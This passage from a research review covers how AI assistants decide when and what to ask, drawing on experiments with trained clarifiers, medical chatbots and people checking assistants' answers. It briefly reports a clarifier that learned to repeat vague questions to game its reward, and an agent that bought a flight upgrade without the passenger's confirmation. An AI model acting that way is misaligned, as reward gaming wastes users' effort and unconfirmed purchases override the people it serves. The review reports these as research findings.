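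C(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If eight of the assistant's ten actions assumed a flat near the hospital, at most a fifth of the original value is left. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is too strict for viewings that Maya can cancel.

The researchers then measured the effect on 84 tasks with a detail removed. They prevented the agents from asking and supplied the detail themselves at a chosen point, measured as a percentage of the actions the agent needed with full instructions. The score is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows results for two kinds of missing detail (the goal, or which data to use) on short tasks with software tools and on code repair.

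| Missing detail | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data, tool tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Data, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it late didn't help. Learning which data to use lost its value more gradually the later it happened. This makes sense, because an agent that has used the wrong data may be able to keep part of its work, whereas nearly everything it does toward the wrong goal is wasted.

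The abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. The code-repair results contradict this, since agents still benefited from clarification at 90%. On the tool tasks, the late drop for missing data (0.25 against 0.33) is a difference of about two cases out of 28. The numbers are noisy elsewhere too, since agents that learned at 10% which data to use did better on code repair than agents that knew from the start.

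In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran each model 100 times on simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first two rates are far higher than most of those in Su and Cardie's test. The models were newer, the tasks were longer, and having a tool for asking may prompt a model to ask, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the higher rates.

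The researchers conclude that the models ask about goals too late. That may be right, but the evidence comes mostly from tasks other than the office ones. On the office tasks, the timing of goal information made no measurable difference, because even agents with full instructions succeeded only 20% of the time. Asking more often wasn't associated with better results, either. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%, though the two models differ in many other ways. Newer versions from the same companies have since overtaken all three models.

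### Why a guess beats a question in training

Developers train chat models partly on people's preferences. A rater reads a conversation, compares several possible next replies and picks the best. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested that this is why models guess instead of asking. A complete answer looks better to the rater than a question that hasn't produced anything yet, even if the answer rests on an assumption.

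In the two-flat example, asking Maya a question first beats recommending flat A at once, by 8.6 to 6.8, but only because of the recommendation that follows her answer. A rater who judges only the first reply doesn't see that later recommendation, and so compares a question that recommends no flat with a reply that recommends one.

Su and Cardie give a similar explanation. It is plausible, but neither team tested whether it explains the behaviour of commercial models, whose training is mostly secret. Too little reasoning seems a less likely cause, since REVOIR's developers found that models didn't ask more sensibly when they reasoned for longer.

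Zhang and colleagues changed what the rater sees. They used the same collection of factual questions as Su and Cardie, in which different annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as a separate user who wanted it. Their method has five steps:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated version of each user replies to each clarifying question.
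3. The model reads the reply and answers the original question.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users who wanted that answer. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely.

If three users each have a different *Annie* in mind, a direct answer can satisfy only one and scores 1/3. Asking "Which film do you mean?" scores 1 if the model can then name all three casts correctly. If it can name only one, asking also scores 1/3, and the direct answer wins the tie. The rule therefore discourages questions whose answers the model can't use.

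The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which combines the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it answered directly. A version trained on examples of clarifying questions always asked one before answering, and scored 31.5. Further training with an ordinary reward model, built from ratings of single replies, brought that version to 30.9, while training with the new labels raised it to 36.5. This supports part of the explanation, because the single-reply ratings were a poor guide to which question to ask. It doesn't test whether such ratings make models ask too seldom, since all three trained versions asked every time.

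The gain may also come partly from the simulated users. Clarifying questions should help most when a request is ambiguous, yet Gemma, another of the models, improved more on clear requests (from 26.1 to 40.7) than on ambiguous ones (from 16.8 to 28.6). Zhang and colleagues think that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated user knew the answer it was supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can hint strongly at the answer without containing it. The study included no real people, who don't already know the answer when they ask who played Annie.

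### Rewarding the whole conversation

Looking one exchange ahead is enough for a question about a film, but not for planning a move or writing a document. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations:

1. The model drafts a reply, which may be an answer, a question or a mixture.
2. A simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. The program can repeat this to see several ways the conversation might go.
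3. The program scores each conversation as a whole.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the reply in step 1, and training makes high-reward replies more likely.

The score for a conversation is

quality of the result + engagement − min(λ × length, 1)

Quality measures how well the final document, program or answer meets the goal. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Length counts the text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each extra piece of text. The penalty discourages long answers as well as needless questions, and capping it at 1 keeps it from outweighing the other two terms.

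In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user also wanted to remove punctuation and common words, and wrote the code. The trained model first asked what the user preferred. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, but the reward based on the next two or three turns was much higher for the question. Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, but it also directly shows the bias that Zhang and colleagues had suggested.

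The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the original and with a version whose prompt told it to ask questions.

| | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is the average relative gain over the version told to ask. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The trained model's conversations were also shorter. Its interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 on documents, but this is less impressive than it looks because the training rewarded a very similar rating.

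To see whether the habit of asking carried over, the team gave questions about short texts to a version trained only on programming. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. It also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The length penalty evidently didn't stop it from asking too much on a task it hadn't been trained on.

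Wu and colleagues also had 201 online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three versions of the model. People who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who had the original. They were also 15.6% faster than people whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. One participant said that assistant asked "the same questions over and over". One user praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", which is closer to what a reflective question does. Others complained that it asked for information they had already given.

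This is better evidence than a simulation, but the participants rated their own documents. They also had to continue for at least eight turns, while someone choosing a flat can stop after the second question.

### How a reward can produce useless questions

Training teaches a model to ask whatever kind of question earns the most reward, whether or not it helps anyone. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report seeing this in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, where they trained a small model, the clarifier, to assist customer-service agents that exchange goods and change flights. After each action an agent takes, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

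Their reward measures how much an exchange helps the clarifier predict what the customer wants:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

The goal is a written statement of what the customer wants. L is its length in tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, and P is the probability that the clarifier's own language model gives to that text. In one case, a customer named Olivia wants to exchange a pair of trainers and use a gift card. Asking how she wants to pay raised the average log probability from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65. Asking her to confirm the colour and size she had already given lowered it slightly, for a reward of −0.05, which is worse than the zero earned by not asking.

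The simulated customer caused the problem. It was so cooperative that a question like "Is there anything else you'd like to add?" prompted it to reveal the next part of its goal. The clarifier therefore learned to repeat such vague questions, much as GPT-3 kept asking people for other preferences in Lin and colleagues' study. Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter customer that answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all" and gives details only when a question is specific and relevant.

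Training cut the clarifier's questions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. The agent completed 17.8% of its tasks with the trained clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 15.4% with none. With a clarifier trained on another model's assessment of its questions, the agent completed only 13.2%, which suggests that a question can be rated highly without helping the agent. These differences are small for a test of 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%.

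In one of the team's comparisons, dropping the second term of the reward, the probability before the question, cut success to 12.8%. This is puzzling because training ranks candidate questions from the same conversation against each other, and that term is the same for all of them, so removing it shouldn't change the ranking. The drop may come from how that version scored staying silent, or from chance.

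The reward also ignores how much a mistake would matter, as does the information gain measure in the decision theory section. Learning a gift-card number earns a large reward because the number is hard to guess, even if a mistake about it would do the customer little harm. And the method needs a written goal to predict, which researchers can supply for a simulated customer but not for Maya.

*CLAIM* doesn't need a known goal. It uses disagreement between models' answers to decide both when to ask and which question to ask. It groups five models' answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the disagreement is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 when all five agree and about 0.50 when one differs from the other four. The threshold is 0.45, so one differing answer is enough to flag the request.

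On its own, this signal would make an assistant ask too often on two of the three test sets. It flagged 78% of requests in one set, where 62% needed clarification, and 61% in another, where 50% did. On the third set it flagged too few, 73% when 88% needed clarification. Models can disagree about a clear request, for instance because some have the facts wrong, and they can all make the same unwarranted assumption about an unclear one.

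CLAIM therefore adds a second check, in which a reasoning model assesses whether the request lacks essential information. When the two checks conflict, a third model decides the label. The checks conflicted on 52% of the training examples, so the final labels depend heavily on the third model.

All this work happens before deployment. The developers used about 10,000 of the resulting examples to train one small model, first by imitation and then with a reward for choosing the labeled decision. Some examples were requests the model should answer without asking a question, so it also practiced not asking.

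### Where the three abilities come apart

Training seems to improve the questions more than the decision about when to ask them. Besides the models that always asked, Zhang and colleagues trained one that could choose between asking and answering. It asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3 on their F1 measure. When the researchers made it ask equally often but at random, it scored 23.4, so choosing when to ask added less than a point.

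CLAIM's results are similar. On the test set where half the requests needed clarification, the trained model correctly decided whether to ask 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the set where 88% needed clarification, it was right 87% of the time, which is slightly worse than always asking.

Choosing what to ask is a separate skill from deciding whether to ask. When CLAIM's developers stopped selecting questions by how much they reduced disagreement, the model's accuracy in deciding whether to ask fell only from 79.6% to 77.7%, but the share of its questions that concerned the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43%. Even the finished model asked about the right detail only 57 to 64% of the time, depending on the test set. If Maya leaves out her working hours and the assistant asks about her taste in kitchens, it has noticed that something is missing but learns nothing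 useful. When experts and ordinary users compared replies, CLAIM's won more often than they lost against most other models, though ties were more common against the larger ones.

CLAIM's evaluation ends when the model asks, so it can't show whether the answer would have helped. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, answers often didn't help much. Their original agent completed 18.0% of its tasks when it was told everything the customer wanted at the start, and 15.4% when it had only the vague request. Most of its failures had nothing to do with missing information, so even perfect questions could have added only a few percentage points. A stronger agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, gained 6.4 points from the same clarifier.

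An agent can also act before it gets an answer. One passenger in these experiments wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it wasn't clear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. The clarifier asked the right question, but the agent had already bought the upgrade without the passenger's confirmation.

Even combining the skills in one model can lower performance. Zhang and colleagues used one model to ask and another to answer, and when they merged the two, the F1 score for Llama 2 fell from 32.8 to 28.7. People who use a chatbot usually rely on a single model to do both. If a test scores only the questions, an assistant could get full marks for finding out that Maya sleeps during the day, even if it then recommends the flat above the bar.

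## Experiments with people: asking before answering

An assistant can ask Maya the right questions and still recommend the wrong flat. She can turn it down if she notices what is wrong with it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether answering questions first makes people less likely to notice mistakes. They planted mistakes in an assistant's answers and compared people who had answered two clarifying questions with people who had answered none.

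### Two questions and a planted mistake

The 180 participants each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, planning a night in New York or booking dinner for six. Each decision had three parts, and the written instructions for each part set one hard constraint and left one preference open. Half the participants got the assistant's answer immediately. The other half first answered multiple-choice questions about their preferences in two of the three parts.

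In the smart lock decision, which had a one-week deadline, the assistant asked who should fit the lock. For those who chose to fit it themselves, the correct answer recommended that and said the job could be finished within five days. The faulty answer also followed the preference they had just stated, but it mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive, which was too late for the deadline.

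The flat-hunting decision contained a trap much like Maya's service charge. Rent, heat and hot water together could cost no more than $1,550 a month. For participants who wanted more space, the faulty answer proposed a large flat at $1,490 and listed heat and hot water as another $105, which brought the total to $1,595.

Each participant received one correct answer and two with one fault each. The answers were about 200 words long, and the requirements stayed on screen beside them. The instructions did not mention errors. Participants could accept an answer, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant.

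| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
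| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in naming the fault. Participants who had answered questions also read correct answers faster, so the time saved did not come only from puzzling less over mistakes. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who surveyed users about trust would probably have missed the change in their behavior.

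### What the higher acceptance means

Participants who had answered questions accepted more answers of both kinds: 15 points more of the correct ones and 13 points more of the faulty ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 24 points with questions and 22 without, so on this measure participants who had answered questions were just as good at telling a correct answer from a faulty one. The table therefore doesn't show that questions make people careless.

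Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, but suppose that only one in ten is faulty in ordinary use. For every 100 answers, questions would then lead people to accept 13.5 more good ones without asking for changes, and 1.3 more bad ones. Questions would do harm on balance only if the harm from accepting a bad answer were more than about ten times the benefit of accepting a good one as it stands. That is unlikely when someone is choosing earbuds but quite possible when they are choosing a year's lease.

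Part of the rise in acceptance also came from answers that better matched participants' preferences, which is unrelated to checking. Each preference had two options, and the program picked one at random if the assistant hadn't asked. An answer therefore matched all three of a participant's preferences one time in eight without questions, and half the time after two questions. People who got no questions had more reason to want changes, and they asked for a change because of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group.

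This affects the figures for faulty answers too. Someone who dislikes the proposed restaurant may ask for another one without noticing that the first was over budget. The experiment would count this as rejecting a faulty answer, even though the participant missed the fault. On the stricter test of whether participants named the fault, the drop from 38% to 30% could be due to chance.

There is better evidence within the group that answered questions, because some faults were in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about and some were in the part it hadn't:

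| | Accepted the answer unchanged | Named the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in a part the assistant had asked about | 60% | 23% |
| Fault in the part it had not asked about | 43% | 37% |
| No questions at all | 39% | 38% |

Both differences between the first two rows were significant. Each fault appeared equally often in both positions, so differences in how hard the faults were to spot can't explain the result. The second and third rows are nearly the same, which suggests the questions hardly affected how well people caught mistakes elsewhere in the answer. Almost all the increase in how often people accepted faulty answers came from matters the assistant had raised itself.

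Participants didn't always act on the faults they noticed, either. At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong left it unchanged 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing.

### Why people check less, and what might help

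Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first comes from research on how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. Once someone has asked a question, heard the answer and visibly acted on it, both sides tend to treat the matter as settled. A person who has just said they will fit the lock themselves may feel that installation is settled, even though they have said nothing more about the deadline. The second is personalisation. A paragraph that follows the person's own choice looks tailored to their needs, so they read it less critically.

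The researchers suspect that both had an effect. Personalisation would explain why the extra acceptance was mostly in the parts the assistant had asked about. The feeling that matters were settled would explain why participants spent less time on the whole answer and felt less need to double-check it. Participants may also have read the answer more quickly because they had already thought about two of the topics.

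The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the participants who were asked questions also got the answers that fit them better. A follow-up could collect everyone's preferences on a form some days earlier and personalise all the answers equally, but have the assistant ask only half of the participants about those preferences again. If that half still checked less than the other, the exchange itself would be responsible.

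Zheng and colleagues also propose three remedies, none of which they tested:

- The assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as covered could make people check it even less.
- The system could run extra checks on the parts of its answer that follow from its own questions.
- After answering, the assistant could prompt the person to compare the answer with their requirements.

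The second looks the most promising because it takes no effort from the person. A program given both the request and the answer has enough information to detect that two weeks is longer than one. The third is a form of reflective question and would use up some of the time that the clarifying questions had saved.

These effects could be quite different in size outside the experiment. Participants were checking answers against someone else's requirements. In one faulty answer, a neighbour who had to feed the cat for eleven days got a door code that worked for only seven, which a real cat owner would probably have noticed. But real users rarely have a list of their requirements next to the answer, and many mistakes are harder to catch than these. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a statement that contradicted the assistant's own sources.

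Participants accepted 39% of the faulty answers even when the assistant asked no questions. In the two-flat example, proposing stops being better than asking once the person misses a quarter of the mismatches, so a rate of 39% would favour asking. But that example assumed that the assistant would answer correctly after asking. If the answer can still be wrong, the person has to check it either way, and may check less carefully after a question.

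### When the missing facts decide the answer

The questions in that experiment were about taste, and the assistant already had every requirement it needed to avoid the faults. But when someone is deciding whether to see a doctor, a symptom they leave out can make the advice wrong.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use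 at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the group without a chatbot.

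The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of the conversations, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Some of that drop came from people leaving things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants could have passed on every detail in the scenario, but presumably they didn't know which ones mattered.

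The second loss was larger. In roughly half of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, the person left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 39% were correct, so they picked out the right ones hardly better than chance. More questions would address the first loss directly, but would help with the second only if they led to a shorter and more accurate list.

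Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. They argue that medical chatbots will need similar skills, but they didn't test a chatbot that had them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would do better on the scenarios alone, but these models failed when people used them. Replacing the participants with simulated patients would have hidden most of the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did.

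Doctors' interviews supply much of what a diagnosis needs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted.

### Letting the assistant conduct the interview

Google researchers tested whether a chatbot can do this job. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an assistant, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The users described their own real symptoms. One version let them decide what to mention, like an ordinary chatbot. Two covered the topics that medical students learn to ask about, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. The other two chose their own questions.

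To measure accuracy, the team asked participants what a healthcare provider had diagnosed, and clinicians checked in 517 cases whether that diagnosis was among the assistant's first five suggestions. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one, and each was individually more accurate than it. Those that followed the medical topics were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So whether the assistant asks questions seems to matter more than whether it follows the medical topics.

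Of the two versions that chose their own questions, one gave an updated list of possible diagnoses at every turn and the other waited until the end. Both did better than the user-led version. An assistant can therefore give a provisional answer and keep asking questions, which suits people who don't want to wait.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Some user-led chats ended without any list of diagnoses, so part of the difference may come from missing lists rather than missing facts. Fewer than one participant in ten reported a diagnosis, and some already had theirs before the conversation. Breda and colleagues also scored the assistant's list, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded, so the SymptomAI results don't measure the second loss, between the chatbot's suggestion and the person's answer.

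In one failed interview, a participant began with a single word, "Fatigue". The assistant replied with a list of questions about how long it had lasted, whether it came and went, how bad it was and what other symptoms there were. The participant answered only the last, with "Headache", and the assistant sent a second list, about the headache. Clinicians judged that the conversation never produced enough information to support the participant's actual diagnosis, Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. Asking one thing at a time might have worked better with someone who answered in single words.

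A user's answers can also mislead an assistant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this shifted the advice considerably, mostly towards less urgent care. An assistant that asks for background will get more remarks like these, so it has to judge how much weight to give them.

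### Whether people will answer

People seem willing to wait for an answer if the questions look relevant. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who brought their own health questions. In the first, eight out of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns over one that answered at once. Some compared it to talking to a doctor.

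In the second study, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions. Others thought they didn't need to answer, and one mistook the clarifying questions for reflective ones, describing them as "just questions for me to ask myself". So the team moved the assistant's current best answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

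In the fourth study, 130 people tried both this design and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The ordinary model asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies, and the new assistant in 88%. Participants found the new assistant more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference about which to use in future. Conversations about the cause of symptoms grew from 3.3 turns to 5.0, while conversations about other health topics did not get significantly longer. This fits the second study, where people who preferred the ordinary model tended to say their question didn't need narrowing down.

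Sayres and colleagues measured impressions rather than accuracy, and changed the layout and the questions together. Their results are good evidence that people will answer questions they can see, but can't show that the answers led to better advice.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later collected both kinds of rating in a trial of 802 adults preparing for a medical appointment. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions. The others used an assistant built on the same model that first asked about their visit, symptoms and medical history. It then told them what to expect, explained medical terms and suggested topics to raise with the clinician.

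| | Minimal chatbot | Structured assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients who felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Patients satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated topics and summary well matched to the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% |

The questions were only one of several differences between the two tools, so we can't attribute all of these results to them. The most telling result is that clinicians found the structured assistant's list of suggested topics better matched to the patient's health, though they judged the two tools' lists about equally complete. One would expect this if the structured assistant had more information about the patient. About 42% of conversations ended early with the structured assistant and 41% with the minimal chatbot, so the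 questions didn't appear to drive people away.

Patients' ratings of a conversation showed no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same one. Tan and colleagues conclude that patient satisfaction can't be used to measure clinical quality. That is sensible, but the result supports it less strongly than it seems to. The team tested only for correlations stronger than 0.30, and clinicians rated most conversations highly, which left little variation for patients' ratings to correlate with. It is also unclear whether the preparation changed the appointments. Only 59 people who answered the follow-up survey had seen a clinician by then, and about 70% in each group had raised the topics they prepared.

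Tan and colleagues also give their assistant a smaller role than Breda and colleagues do. Tan's assistant was meant to collect just enough information to tailor its help, and to leave the full medical history to the clinician. This makes sense when the patient is about to see a clinician who will ask the remaining questions. A person deciding whether to see a doctor at all has nobody else to ask those questions, so the assistant needs to find out more.

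### When questions help the person as well as the answer

Questions seem more valuable in the medical studies than in the smart lock decision, mainly because a patient may leave out the fact that decides the answer, not realising that it matters. However carefully they read the advice, they can't tell that mentioning one more symptom would have changed it, so the assistant has to draw out the facts. In the lock decision, the person had already given the deadline, and the risk was that the assistant would overlook it. Asking who should fit the lock made the answer more pleasing but no more likely to meet the deadline.

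Asking questions first could even help by making people more willing to accept the answer. Bean and colleagues' participants often didn't accept the right condition when a chatbot suggested it. If questions had made them more willing to accept correct suggestions, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, more of them might have reached the right answer. But two thirds of the conditions those chatbots suggested were wrong, and participants might have accepted more of those too. An interview would help only if it also made the suggestions more accurate, as it seems to have done in SymptomAI.

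Nobody has yet measured both effects in the same people. The medical studies didn't plant mistakes to see whether patients would catch them, and the studies of everyday decisions included no crucial fact for the assistant to discover. An experiment could measure both by giving participants a scenario with a decisive detail they might not think to mention, planting mistakes in some of the assistant's answers, and scoring each person's final decision.

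Until someone runs it, an assistant is safest asking about facts that could change its recommendation, then checking that recommendation against everything the person has already said. Maya's shifts are worth asking about because a street that is quiet at night may be noisy when she needs to sleep. If she says she works nights and the assistant recommends Mill Lane for its quiet afternoons, it should also compare the full monthly cost, including the £90 service charge, with her £1,100 limit. She may be so pleased that the flat suits her sleep that she doesn't add up the cost herself.

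## Experiments with people: one recommendation or several options

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the assistant always gave a single answer, and even people who had answered no questions accepted 39% of the faulty answers unchanged. They might have noticed more of the faults if the assistant had shown them several options, or the arguments for and against each, but they would also have had more to read. Researchers have tested this mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as judging the price of a house. Mistakes are easy to count in these tasks, but the tasks leave out much of what makes Maya's choice hard.

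### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you reasons for and against it, but never gives you an answer. Most AI decision tools work like Bluster, but in a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

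Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions rules out four of seven possible conditions. The doctor picks one of the remaining three to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. The tool lists the signs that support it, such as scarring and bleeding, and the signs against it, such as itchiness and a recent change of colour. The doctor can examine the other two in the same way before deciding.

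The aim is to stop people fixating on one answer. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds more widely, an assistant could help Maya more by telling her what is wrong with her favourite flat than by adding a fourth flat to the list.

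Miller recommends this approach for decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person is accountable and has time to explore. He acknowledges that it doesn't help establish what the affected people value. Such an assistant could tell Maya that Mill Lane is quiet but far from the hospital, and she would still have to work out how much quiet matters to her.

When a tool gives people evidence instead of a recommendation, they may learn about options they would otherwise have ignored, put more effort into the decision, or form their own view before seeing any recommendation. Any of these could improve the decision, and few experiments separate their effects.

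### Judging house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, came closest to separating them. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, given six features such as its age and location. A statistical model had made the same judgement, and the researchers chose the houses so that it was wrong about half of them. For each feature, the model also calculated

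weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | any other price)]

Suppose 30% of expensive houses are in a certain district, but only 10% of other houses are. Being in that district then adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the evidence for a high price. A negative number is evidence against a high price.

One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they had to guess which price the evidence referred to. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

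| | Prediction and its evidence | That evidence alone | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score gets worse when people are confident but wrong, or right but unsure. The group with evidence on all three prices scored significantly better than the other two groups, though the difference was small.

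Hiding the prediction cut overreliance by about 20 percentage points in both groups. But people who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction also agreed with the model less often when it was right. They matched its correct answers only 5 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the prediction and 22 for people who saw evidence on every price. So the improvement seems to come from the information about the other prices, and hiding the prediction seems to have achieved little by itself. Le and colleagues didn't test showing the prediction together with evidence on all three prices, so it isn't clear that they needed to hide it.

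Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw that evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high. An assistant could mislead Maya in the same way if it gave her balanced arguments based on an out-of-date listing.

Which format works better also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all three prices made people 21 points less likely to repeat a wrong answer but 7 points less likely to give a right one. If those rates stayed the same for a more accurate model, the recommendation would lead to more right answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price can still choose another wrong one.

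### A lower bar for saying yes

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked them to decide, yes or no, whether a particular theme was present. Some of the words were chosen to mislead. Some people had no help. The others had an AI recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or only the tools. The AI was right 70% of the time.

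Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. That is roughly what Le and colleagues' rates would predict, since 70% is close to the break-even point, although the tasks are very different. However, the groups made different kinds of mistake. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people needed before saying yes with

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where *H* is the share of real themes people accepted, *F* is the share of false ones they accepted, and *Z* converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a *c* of about 0.5. If they become readier to say yes and accept 69% and 31%, *c* falls to 0, but they are no better at telling the two apart and their accuracy hardly changes.

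All three groups that saw a recommendation had a lower *c* than people without help, by 0.19 to 0.34. The group with only the exploring tools didn't differ significantly from people without help. Adding those tools to a recommendation didn't remove the shift, so an assistant that recommends one flat and then offers to discuss others may still make Maya more inclined to say yes. People who knew more about the task did it better but didn't have a different threshold.

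Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. But people without help were very reluctant to say yes, with an estimated *c* of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral value of zero. Whether the shift is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. It would be harmful if saying yes meant accusing someone of a crime, as in the forensic case that inspired the task. If Maya has been turning down every flat because none is perfect, the shift might help her.

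### Starting from the person's own reasoning

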